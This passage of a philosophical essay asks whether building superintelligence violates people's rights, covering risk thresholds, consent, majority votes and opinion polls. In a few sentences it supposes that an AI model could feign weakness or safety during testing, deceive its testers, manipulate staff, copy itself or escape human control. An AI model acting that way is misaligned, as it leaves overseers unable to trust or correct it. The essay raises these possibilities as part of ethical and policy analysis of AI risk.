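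Developers could reply with another of Smith's examples. Someone dumps poison into a river, but a high fence keeps people away from the water and trespassers face prosecution. Anyone who gets poisoned must have climbed the fence, which calls for an explanation, so the harm is abnormal. That remains true even if so many people live downstream that somebody will probably climb the fence. AI companies also have safeguards, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release, and a catastrophe would require those safeguards to fail.

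However, this only helps if the failure of the safeguards would be abnormal, and Häggström gives reasons to doubt that. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and users kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A capable enough model could also pretend to be weaker or safer than it is. Trespassing is not abnormal when the fence has known holes. Also, the people poisoned in Smith's example climbed the fence themselves, while the victims of an AI catastrophe would have done nothing to expose themselves to the danger.

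A weakness of Smith's account is that what counts as abnormal depends on how one describes the act. Smith admits that a complete theory would need a principled way of choosing the description. Extinction is a bizarre result of "releasing a chatbot" but a less surprising one of "releasing a superintelligence whose goals nobody could set". The second description better reflects what the developers know.

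The other weakness is that probability makes no difference on this account. If developers reduced the danger to a lottery with a 10^-30 chance of disaster, the disaster would still need no special explanation, so on this account they would still be violating everyone's rights. Most people would let them go ahead. Smith suggests that people might have a right against high probabilities of harm as well as one against normal harms, but adding that right would not permit anything the right against normal harms forbids. Normalcy is a good reason to reject a developer's excuse that disaster is unlikely, but it can't be the only test of whether a risk violates people's rights.

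### Figures that scientists have accepted

Physicists faced a similar question during the Second World War, when J. Robert Oppenheimer and others considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1959 article by the writer Pearl Buck, who had interviewed the physicist Arthur Compton. He told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Some later accounts give the figure as one in three million.

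Probably no one calculated such a probability. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no such figure in the physicists' report, which argues that a runaway reaction could not happen. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". But Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article, so Kent infers that Compton regarded three in a million as roughly the highest acceptable risk, even in a war against Nazi Germany. With today's population, a risk of that size would mean 24,000 expected deaths.

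Kent's main subject is a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State. Some people feared that it could create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert the whole planet into strange matter. Physicists replied partly that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature without destroying the Moon or stars. One group calculated from this that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 × 10^-8, and called that bound "safe and stringent".

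Kent multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. No government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. Kent argues that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad, because people generally prefer a certain loss to a gamble that loses the same amount on average, and because killing everyone is at least as bad, per life lost, as killing one person. The leader of the panel at the European laboratory CERN called the multiplication "absurd".

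Kent then compared the collider with British rules for nuclear waste, which set the highest acceptable risk of killing about five people at one in a million per year. That is 5 × 10^-6 expected deaths a year. Dividing by a world population of six billion gives a limit on extinction risk of about 10^-15 a year. Kent noted that including future generations would make the limit stricter.

Häggström is more cautious about multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, because the same method can justify giving up almost anything to avoid an absurdly unlikely disaster. He thinks the figure of 8,000 expected deaths should count very heavily but does not settle the matter alone. His concern has little relevance to a 5% risk, which is not tiny.

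Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working on safety at OpenAI in 2023, is at the other extreme. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

| Figure | Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
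|---|---|---|
| Limit that Kent derives from nuclear-waste rules | 10^-15 a year | 0.000008 a year |
| Physicists' upper bound for the Brookhaven collider | 2 × 10^-8 over ten years | 160 |
| Compton's reported limit | 3 × 10^-6 | 24,000 |
| Aaronson's Faust parameter | 2% | 160 million |

A Faust parameter is separate from an estimate of the risk. In a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson put the chance that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction at around 2%, and gave a similar or higher chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity. Aaronson has since moved towards the pessimists, writing in a later post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that after failing to see as far ahead as they did, "the least I can do is ...".

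The figures in the table span 13 orders of magnitude, which supports the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary. But they also measure different things. Kent asks how much risk governments should let scientists impose on the public, while a Faust parameter is the gamble one person would take. Aaronson is free to accept a 2% risk to his own life, but other people's parameters may be zero, and under step 1, risking their lives requires their permission.

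In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to do a calculation like Compton's before releasing a superintelligence. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark's own calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Tegmark and three students, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that such an AI escapes human control. Step 1 requires the probability of death, which is not quite the same. The paper also presents its method as a way to estimate the constant once researchers have tested the method in more realistic settings.

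AI looks worse than Compton's case because nobody has as strong an argument that a superintelligence cannot escape control as physicists had that the atmosphere could not ignite. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that igniting the atmosphere "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". If the air had caught fire, physicists would have had to explain how well-established physics had failed, so on Smith's account the disaster would have been highly abnormal.

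### Small risks that add up

Häggström warns against applying a 2% limit to each new model separately. If OpenAI may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, it may presumably take another with GPT-6, and its competitors may do the same. If each release independently carries a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving n releases is 0.98^n. After 35 releases that is about 0.49, so extinction is more likely than survival. To keep the total risk below 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

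The total depends heavily on the assumption that the risks are independent. Suppose instead there is a 2% chance that present methods produce a lethal system, and that if they do, the first release will kill everyone. If people survive the first release, they will survive the other 34 too, so the total risk stays at 2%. The true total is probably somewhere between these two figures. Surviving one release is some evidence that the methods are safe, but later models are more capable and may be dangerous in new ways. Tegmark and the students also calculate that if the same risk recurs at regular intervals, the chance of keeping control falls exponentially over time.

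The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith found a related problem for any absolute constraint with a risk threshold (*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, 2006). In their example, a skier is about to kill several people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Suppose it is always wrong to shoot a skier who poses the threat innocently but permissible to shoot one who poses it on purpose, and that shooting is forbidden when the chance of innocence is above 5%. Suppose also that there are two such skiers on separate slopes, each with a 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is permissible. But shooting both carries a 1 − 0.96^2 = 7.8% chance of killing an innocent person, so doing both is forbidden. It seems absurd that two permissible acts, neither of which affects the other, should add up to a forbidden one.

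AI developers could exploit a risk threshold that applies to each step separately. A project might consist of 500 steps, each adding a 0.01% risk of extinction. Every step would pass a threshold of 0.1%, but together they would carry a risk of about 4.9%.

One of several replies Huemer considers is that the constraint forbids only intentional harm, and people usually know their own intentions for certain. Huemer thinks this fails because people can intend to harm someone while being unsure whether that person is innocent. The reply also wouldn't help critics of AI, because developers don't intend to harm anybody.

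A better reply is to apply the threshold to the whole series of acts. Huemer objects that this would abolish criminal justice. Even if courts convicted people only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, they would almost certainly convict someone innocent over millions of trials. It is also unclear whose acts to count. If each jury must count the risks that earlier juries took, later juries will need stronger evidence to convict.

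Counting releases together is less absurd than counting trials together, because a society needs courts but can do without a 36th AI model. One company's releases could, however, use up the whole allowance and leave a rival forbidden to release an equally safe model. That may seem unfair to the rival, but fishing quotas work in a similar way, since the effect on the fish stock depends on the total catch and not on who takes it.

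The threshold could instead limit only the risk to each person. Criminal trials would then remain permissible, because each trial endangers a different defendant and no innocent person faces much risk of conviction. Huemer notes that the paradox returns when several acts endanger the same person, but thinks such cases are less common. With superintelligence they would be normal, since every release endangers everyone alive. The most natural fix is to limit the total risk that each person bears from all developers together. This fits the idea of a right well, because 35 independent 2% risks of death add up to a 51% risk for the person who faces them, whoever imposes them.

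Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute constraints. If the reason against an act that is certain to violate a right has weight W, then the reason against an act with probability p of violating it has weight p × W. Two small risks then count for about as much as one risk twice the size, and the paradox disappears. But a large enough benefit could outweigh any such reason, so this solution weakens the constraint that step 4 depends on.

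This matters most for developers who say that each new model is only a small step beyond the last, but none of it helps a developer who expects a single project to carry a 5% or 10% risk.

### When nobody knows the probability

All these limits assume that someone knows how big the risk is. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they deploy it. They chose to create the danger, and they know far more about the system than the people it endangers.

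One objection is that demanding proof of safety would bring back paralysis, since nobody can prove that crossing a street won't lead to a world war. So critics should first have to show that the danger is credible, and with AI they can point to a known mechanism and to warnings from the developers themselves. Once they have shown this, it is hard to get the risk down to a reassuring level just by doubting the pessimists. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is zero, but allows a 10% chance that it is 1%, should still put the overall risk at 0.1%. To get below one in a million, they would have to give the 1% figure a probability of less than one in 10,000, and nobody has the evidence for that much confidence.

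Aaronson objects that demanding ever more safety can do great harm. In the 1970s and 1980s, activists helped burden nuclear power with regulation, and the world burned more fossil fuel instead. Aaronson also suggested in 2023 that wonder and curiosity should outweigh fear until AI did at least some small fraction of the harm that people accept from cars and toasters. The history of nuclear power is a good reason to consider the harm that delay can do. But waiting for the first deaths before acting works only when a disaster leaves survivors who can learn from it, as accidents at power stations do.

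Developers now rely heavily on tests of what a model can do. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that the company needed to research these risks further. Häggström compares this with the physicists' 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere, which also ended by recommending further work. Besides the possibility that a model deceives its testers, testing can itself be risky because a company must run the model and let its own staff interact with it. If the model were dangerously good at manipulating people, the staff would already be exposed.

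Better evidence could be a theoretical argument, like Bethe's, that a system built in a certain way could not acquire harmful goals or could not act on them. The argument would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose it concludes that the risk is one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance it contains a mistake, and the risk is 1% if it does. The overall risk is then about 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, a companion to Kent's article, makes a similar point about the collider. When the possible outcome is a global catastrophe, even a one in a million chance of error is "far from negligible", so somebody should have the job of looking for flaws in the safety case.

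The collider's defenders could also point to billions of years of natural collisions, but there is no comparable natural record for superintelligence. Years of safe experience with weaker models are some evidence, though a model too weak to overpower anyone is a poor guide to what a stronger one would do. Experiments on whether weaker systems can reliably supervise stronger ones are more relevant, and Tegmark's group is trying to turn them into a forecast.

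Kent also thinks it matters who judges the evidence and when. The first version of one safety report on the collider stated that bounds as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Its writers withdrew such reassurances after Kent criticised them, but as far as Kent knew, the laboratory never sought new authorisation. Kent recommends agreeing on an acceptable limit on risk well before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and including experts who have no stake in it. AI companies do not meet that standard when they write their own safety frameworks and decide for themselves whether a model has passed.

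## Who could consent: each person, a majority or a government

Step 3 of the argument is that nobody has adequately authorised AI developers to impose the risk, so it matters what would count as adequate. Authorisation could be actual consent, which a person gives with adequate information and freedom to refuse, or collective authorisation, which a vote, a legislature or a treaty gives for a whole population. Some developers might instead rely on hypothetical consent, the agreement that informed and reasonable people would give, which the next section discusses.

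### Informed consent in medicine

Medicine has the most developed rules about actual consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient's agreement is valid only if the patient can make the decision, has heard and understood the relevant facts, and agrees voluntarily. Without valid agreement, doctors may not perform a substantial procedure on a competent adult, even if they all recommend it and other people would benefit. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion, and the surgeon has to respect that even if the patient will die. People who join a medical trial can also leave it later.

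Suppose an AI developer tried to meet this standard for one person, a nurse in Lagos. The developer would have to tell her that the project might kill her, that nobody can measure the probability, and that one alternative is to wait. She would have to understand all this and be free to refuse. But if she refused, the developer could not exclude her from the risk of extinction and go ahead with everyone else, the way a surgeon can treat other patients when one refuses. If she agreed and later changed her mind, it might be too late to shut the system down.

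The rules for refusing are much looser than the rules for agreeing. If a patient turns down a safe and useful operation because of a simple misunderstanding, and there is no time to correct it, doctors still may not operate by force. So a patient can know too little to give valid consent but still validly refuse. If the same is true of superintelligence, then people who have barely heard of it can refuse the risk, although they can't yet consent to it.

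### One refusal among eight billion

If all but one in a million people agreed to the project, 8,000 people would still refuse, so giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban. But Sven Ove Hansson, who defended the fair exchange of risks, thinks anything less should not be called "informed consent", because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted by Häggström). Häggström concludes that informed consent, a medical concept, is badly suited to engineering projects that affect a whole society. He thinks technological progress would have stopped if everyone had always had a veto.

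Hansson has two other objections to using informed consent for groups. The first is that it is often unclear who belongs to the affected group. This is a problem for a chemical plant, whose fumes may drift a long way, but not for extinction, which would affect everyone. The second is that under informed consent people only accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should also help to work out the alternatives. This objection applies strongly to AI. A public that could only say yes or no to one company's superintelligence could not ask for specialised medical systems, a slower schedule or a project under public control.

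Häggström's worry about progress is weaker if the veto covers only serious risks of death, as the right in step 1 does. Nobody could then have used it to stop the printing press or electric light. It would block only the few projects that seriously endanger everyone, and letting people block those is not obviously absurd.

Even this limited veto has bad results. Anyone on earth could demand a fortune for agreeing. Or suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of wiping out humanity, and the only way to deflect it is with a rocket that has a 5% chance of doing the same. Launching the rocket still seems permissible if one person objects. So anyone who thinks that only unanimous consent is adequate has to make an exception for emergencies. Medicine also lets doctors act without consent in an emergency when they don't know what the patient wants. AI developers could ask people what they want, so they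 would need a different justification.

Jukka Varelius, another philosopher whom Häggström cites, tries to defend informed consent for group decisions. Varelius thinks that individual vetoes are sometimes appropriate even in these decisions, and that when they are not, each person should have as much power over the decision as their interests at stake warrant. For example, a landowner who has no use for a field should not be able to veto a project there if other people need it to survive. With superintelligence, nearly everyone has the same enormous interest at stake, their own life. Varelius's proposal might then justify giving everyone either a veto or an equal vote.

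Governments make many life-and-death decisions without asking each citizen. For example, they change traffic rules in ways that affect how many people die, sometimes as an experiment, and hardly anyone thinks every driver has to agree first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thorough consent becomes more necessary as an intervention gets riskier, more controversial and greater in its impact, and when the people carrying it out have conflicts of interest and nobody supervises them. Superintelligence is an extreme case on nearly all these counts. Unlike extinction, a new speed limit can also be reversed if deaths rise.

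### Consent to changing the climate

The closest case in the literature is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. One method is to inject sulphate particles into the atmosphere. This would affect everyone, with no way to opt out, and scientists are deeply uncertain about the consequences. Under a set of guidelines called the Oxford Principles, researchers should notify and consult the people their experiments affect and, ideally, obtain their prior informed consent.

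Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, finds it practically impossible to get consent from everyone, and impossible even in theory to get it from future generations. An easier approach is to infer consent from how people have behaved in similar situations, such as by accepting another technology with about the same risk. Wong objects that this requires an objective way of comparing risks, which may not exist when the dangers are so uncertain. It also assumes that people's values stay the same over time and in different areas of life. And it would let experts decide for everyone else by announcing what they had already accepted.

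In 2009, three other writers on geoengineering, Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, wanted researchers to follow a rule of informed consent. By 2013 they had replaced it with political legitimacy, arguing that a decision is legitimate if it comes from legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Wong, who does not take sides, points out that this standard will satisfy people who are happy to leave decisions to representatives, but not those who think citizens should take part directly.

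Critics who demand everyone's informed consent to superintelligence may also have to replace that demand with a standard of political legitimacy. This standard is demanding too, since existing institutions represent all of humanity only loosely, if at all. It also requires respect for moral rights, which brings back the original problem. If people have a right not to face a serious risk of death, an institution that approves such a risk may be violating their rights, however fairly it represents them.

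Wong also distinguishes between making a public decision legitimate and justifying a risk to the individuals who bear it. Wong thinks that even if a legitimate institution approved geoengineering, people would still owe a moral justification to anyone it put at risk of significant harm. Similarly, a government could authorize an AI company to proceed, and some people could still have a complaint.

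Others think critics of geoengineering rely too much on consent. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), writing as the climate crisis worsens and action remains slow, argue in *Earned Consent* that other considerations can override the need for consent. Some AI developers would like to argue similarly that the need to fight disease can override the need for consent to AI risk. But people have already caused climate change and now have to deal with it, while a hostile superintelligence will not exist unless someone builds it.

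### Using the products and staying silent

People have not agreed to the risk of extinction just by using AI, though a developer might say they have. People can consent without words, as when a patient holds out an arm for a nurse's needle, but they always consent to a particular act under a particular description. The patient has agreed to a blood test, and the nurse can't treat that as permission to remove a kidney. Likewise, someone who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday has agreed to use a chatbot, but not to let its maker build something far more powerful that might kill them.

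Inferring consent from people's acceptance of similar risks would not help either, because even the critics think current models carry little risk of extinction. Using a product also doesn't show that people are happy with it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it. Many users also have little choice, because their employers expect them to use it.

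Paying customers are a harder case because their money helps fund the next model. Someone who knows that and keeps paying may have a weaker complaint than someone who has never used AI. But paying could weaken only the customer's own complaint, and the risk also falls on people who have never paid an AI company.

Silence is even worse evidence of consent. A committee chair who asks for objections and hears none can reasonably assume that everyone agrees, because the members know the proposal, know how the chair will interpret silence, and can object freely. Most people have never been in that position with superintelligence. Many have never heard that anyone is trying to build it, and no one has told them where to object. Tens of thousands of people have also objected by signing the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

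Some political philosophers, following John Locke, think that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it. If so, perhaps citizens also consent to whatever their government lets companies do. But tacit consent would not be enough for most medical experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that the same principle covers both cases, so that tacit consent is either enough for experiments or not enough for governments. If the standards differ, the one for experiments fits superintelligence better than the one for ordinary government, because its makers would be trying something new and dangerous on people without knowing how it will turn out.

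### Children and others who cannot decide

More than two billion people are under 18, and many of them are too young to understand the question. Some adults have severe dementia or serious intellectual disabilities. In medicine, someone else, usually a parent or another relative, decides for such patients, or doctors follow instructions the patient wrote while still able to decide.

Parents have to use this power for the child's good. They may accept a 5% risk of death from heart surgery if the child will probably die without it, but they may not enrol a healthy child in an experiment with the same risk to help other people. So a parent could agree to the risk of superintelligence only if they believed the gamble was good for that child. It might be good for a child with a fatal disease. But a healthy six-year-old has perhaps 70 years to lose and can probably wait for a safer version, so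 that child's parents have a strong reason to refuse. An AI developer who is also a parent can't decide for anyone else's children.

Nobody can speak in quite the same way for people who don't yet exist. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) argues that the debate about whether future generations would consent to inherited genetic changes is so confused that informed consent gives no reason to restrict such changes. The rights-based case for a pause avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on future people.

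### What a majority can authorise

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises a paper in which Bostrom mostly favours building superintelligence soon. Häggström complains that the paper doesn't mention consent, and thinks this suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". He thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking the most momentous step in human history. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which he again rejects because it would amount to a blanket prohibition.

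If 60% of people agreed, 3.2 billion would not have. It is hard to see how the majority could give up those people's right to life for them. Suppose ten people are on an island, and six vote that all ten must play Russian roulette. The four who voted against it have much the same complaint as if there had been no vote. Many constitutions protect basic rights so that majorities can't vote them away.

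On the other hand, democracies have conscripted soldiers and sent them into battles where the chance of death was far above 5%. Most people who accept conscription see it as a defence against an enemy who threatens the whole country, and they don't think it should apply to small children. But their acceptance shows that many people believe a legitimate government can sometimes impose a serious risk of death on citizens who object.

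A defender of majority rule could add that if a minority can block superintelligence, the majority must go without whatever good it would have done. When people can't all get their way, giving each of them an equal vote seems fair. This is a good way to decide where to build an airport, but the losing sides in a vote on superintelligence would be in very different positions. If its supporters lose, they can try again in a few years, although some of them will have died by then. If its opponents lose and the system kills everyone, there can be no second vote. Many countries require more than a simple majority to change their constitutions, and the case for a supermajority is even stronger here.

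How much a vote can achieve also depends on why people have a right against risk. If the main wrong is domination, then a fair vote followed by strict public control removes most of it. But if each person has a right to be safe, as McCarthy and Bowen think, then it seems only that person can waive it. A majority vote could still be a reason, perhaps a strong one, to override the right. The people who lost the vote would have a complaint, but a weaker one than everybody has now.

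The 2025 statement on superintelligence is vaguer than Häggström about who has to agree. It requires scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in", but leaves open which public has to agree, how large a majority would be enough, and who would measure it. Requiring both makes sense. If the public wanted a system that most experts thought would kill everyone, the public would probably be misinformed. And even if the experts all agreed that a system was safe enough, they could not accept the remaining risk on everyone else's behalf.

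### Whether one country can decide for the rest

Suppose the United States Congress passed a law allowing American companies to build superintelligence. This would be much better than letting the companies decide, since Congress answers to voters. But Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. Everyone else would face the same risk of extinction without being asked, because they have no vote in American elections.

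William Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI working to align its systems with human intentions, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that anyone making such a high-risk decision should seek authority that is as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, was kept secret from most of Congress, and Saunders thinks such secrecy needs an extremely strong justification. When a risk affects the whole world, he says, developers should ideally involve people outside the United States and try to find out what the public thinks, rather than relying on governments alone. At the very least, he wants the people deciding to include some who don't have large amounts of money or power at stake.

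Saunders accepts that developers may have to stop seeking broader authority at some point, for example because time is short or because enemies might learn too much. This is sensible advice for someone who has to decide either way, but the rights-based argument requires more. A surgeon who can't reach a patient's family before an optional operation waits rather than operating with the best permission available. Under step 3, a developer who has sought the broadest authority available and still not found enough must also wait.

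OpenAI's original safety framework fell short even of Saunders's advice. The chief executive was the main person deciding whether a dangerous model had become safe enough to release, and could overrule the safety advisers. According to Saunders, it was unclear whether anyone outside the company would have a role. Saunders also recalls a senior executive asking whether OpenAI might sometimes want to release a model in its own highest risk category. Saunders and others objected, and the company committed not to release such models without first reducing the risk.

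An international treaty could represent many more people than one legislature, but some of the governments negotiating it would never face a free election. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give control of the agreement to an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. They want to limit how many countries must approve a change so that the agreement can adapt quickly. But this could let two governments, representing about a fifth of humanity, decide when the halt ends. It would be safer to let a small council tighten the restrictions but require much broader agreement to lift them, since lifting them would put everyone at risk.

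In November 2026 several AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Newsweek reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured giving up human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. If voters should control what a superintelligence gets to decide, they should also have a say in whether a company may build one.

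### What voters would need to know

Häggström thinks democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he wrote that "we have none of this". AI has become a bigger political issue since then. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), published before the American midterm elections of November 2026, reported a study in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But those voters were electing members of Congress, and could not choose a candidate's position on AI separately from the candidate's other positions. A candidate who promised to permit superintelligence might have won because of their position on taxes.

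Voters can make an informed decision without a reliable estimate of the risk, as long as they know that nobody has one. They would also need to know what developers believe about the danger, how their models have behaved in tests, how any gains would be shared, and what the alternatives are. Companies hold much of this information. Saunders describes how OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of equity worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. After the agreements restricting this criticism became public, OpenAI took steps to undo them. If similar agreements had remained in force, people might have voted without hearing from the most worried insiders.

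People may also not realise how little they know about AI. The Rutgers survey of August 2026 found a gap between what people knew about it and what they thought they knew. One remedy would be to hold a long public debate before any vote, with funding for both sides. Another would be to choose a few thousand people at random from around the world, let them question developers and critics for several weeks, and publish their conclusions. This could help everyone else make a better decision, although the group could not consent on their behalf.

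### What surveys have found

The most detailed recent surveys on these questions come from the United States. Several asked about the speed of AI development, including the AP-NORC poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) and the survey in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Americans to business* (Axios, 2025) and *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) report surveys that made people choose between speed and caution.

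Surveys by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and the AI Policy Institute (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026) asked more directly about systems smarter than humans. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) asked whether creating AI is wrong in itself, and its results are more favourable to AI.

| Survey | Who and when | Question or choice | Result |
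|---|---|---|---|
| Ortutay and Sanders | US adults, September 2026 | Speed of AI development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Speed at which AI is advancing | Too quickly 63%, right pace 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Axios | Americans, May 2025 | Build AI slowly, even if that delays breakthroughs, or quickly, even with mistakes | Slowly 77%, quickly 23% |
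| Balara | US registered voters, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | Careful about 80%, rapid about 20% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September to October 2025 | Nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe | Agree 64% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 US likely voters, June 2026 | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | Agree 82%, disagree 8% |
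| AI Policy Institute | Same voters | A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | Standards 66%, ban 21% |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Americans, 2026 | Creating AI would be wrong whatever the benefits | Disagree 49.5% |

Americans want more caution than they think they are getting. Only 5% of the people in the Future of Life Institute survey supported fast, unregulated development, which the institute describes as the current situation. It is less clear that they want a pause. The institute's fuller analysis of the survey (2025) found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported similar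 support for the bill, which would also ban superintelligence. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it.

Much of the disagreement between polls comes from their wording. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 63% chose a ban when the only other option was no regulation, but only 21% did when they could choose mandatory standards instead. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative included safety rules, although the wording of the ban stayed the same. So a poll that only asks whether people support a pause may be measuring a general wish for some kind of action.

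Opponents of a pause can fairly cite the 66% who preferred standards. However, the standards in that question included safeguards to stop AI from evading human control. If step 2 is right, nobody yet knows how to build such safeguards for superintelligence, so a government that strictly enforced the standards would have to stop companies from building it. The people who chose standards may have expected development to continue safely, and the survey can't show what they would choose if they believed that was impossible.

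The 82% figure also needs some caution, because the institute asked people only whether they agreed with a statement and gave them no opposing argument. It recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join, and reports a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Even so, only a very large bias could turn 82% against 8% into majority support for building superintelligence before anyone can control it.

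The Wisconsin survey is evidence against the idea that Americans object to AI as such. In it, 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever the benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. But AI includes translation software and systems that read medical scans, and someone can welcome those while opposing superintelligence. The question was also about whether creating AI is wrong in itself, and the rights-based argument doesn't depend on that.

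### Why a poll is not permission

Telling a pollster that you would probably lend your car to a neighbour doesn't give the neighbour permission to take it, or to take anyone else's car. Similarly, a thousand people who told a pollster that they supported superintelligence would not have authorised a company to risk their lives, or the lives of the billions of people who weren't polled.

A vote differs from a poll because people know beforehand what will follow from it, everyone entitled to vote can take part, and the result binds the government. People also often answer polls without much thought. Even Saunders's suggestion that developers measure public opinion is best understood as advice about how to inform a decision, since nobody in a poll has agreed to be bound by the result.

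Polls can still be good evidence that people have not agreed. A company that claims the public has tacitly accepted the risk has to explain why 82% of likely voters said companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can demonstrate control. The company can't dismiss these answers just by pointing out that most people know little about AI. In medicine, at least, a patient's refusal counts even if it rests on a mistake, and a surgeon who wants to operate has to change the patient's mind first.

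The critics' argument doesn't depend on the polls, because step 3 requires only that nobody has given adequate authorisation. That would still be true if the figures were reversed and 82% were in favour. But favourable polls would suggest that developers could get permission by asking for it properly. The actual polls suggest that developers would lose an American vote on building superintelligence before anyone can control it, and might win one on continuing under strict safety rules. They would still need to ask the 96% of people who live outside the United States.

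## Whether a favourable gamble can replace consent

AI developers might admit that nobody authorised them but argue that they didn't need authorisation, because nobody has a complaint if building superintelligence improves every living person's prospects. Critics find this reply the hardest to answer because it contradicts step 4, the claim that expected benefits can't replace authorisation.

The reply also avoids the usual objection to trading lives for benefits, which is that it sacrifices some people for others. Unlike a surgeon who kills one patient to save five, AI developers put at risk the same people who stand to gain.

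### Risky surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supplies the numbers for this reply. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead likens developing superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of death. With it, the patient might die during surgery but could gain many years of better health.

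Everyone has a fatal condition in this sense, because everyone ages. About 170,000 people die every day. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch immediately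 kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a risk of exactly 97%, the average person would have a 3% chance of 1,400 years. That is worth 42 expected years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. At the AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, it would be worth 1,330.

The limit depends heavily on how much people would gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the highest worthwhile risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also made all 60 years twice as good, the limit would be 67%. Even 33% is higher than most estimates of the risk researchers have given.

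Bostrom acknowledges that this analysis counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. His more complicated models include the option of waiting for safety research to reduce the risk. He says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy, but he offers a practical motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards superintelligence and then being ready to pause briefly before putting it to full use.

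Bostrom's calculation is about what would be good for people. He does not argue that a good enough gamble makes consent unnecessary, so a developer who draws that conclusion needs a further argument.

### What people would agree to

One such argument appeals to hypothetical consent. A surgeon can operate on an unconscious patient who is bleeding to death and say afterwards that the patient would have agreed. A developer might likewise say that people would agree to a gamble that raises everyone's life expectancy from 40 years to 1,330.

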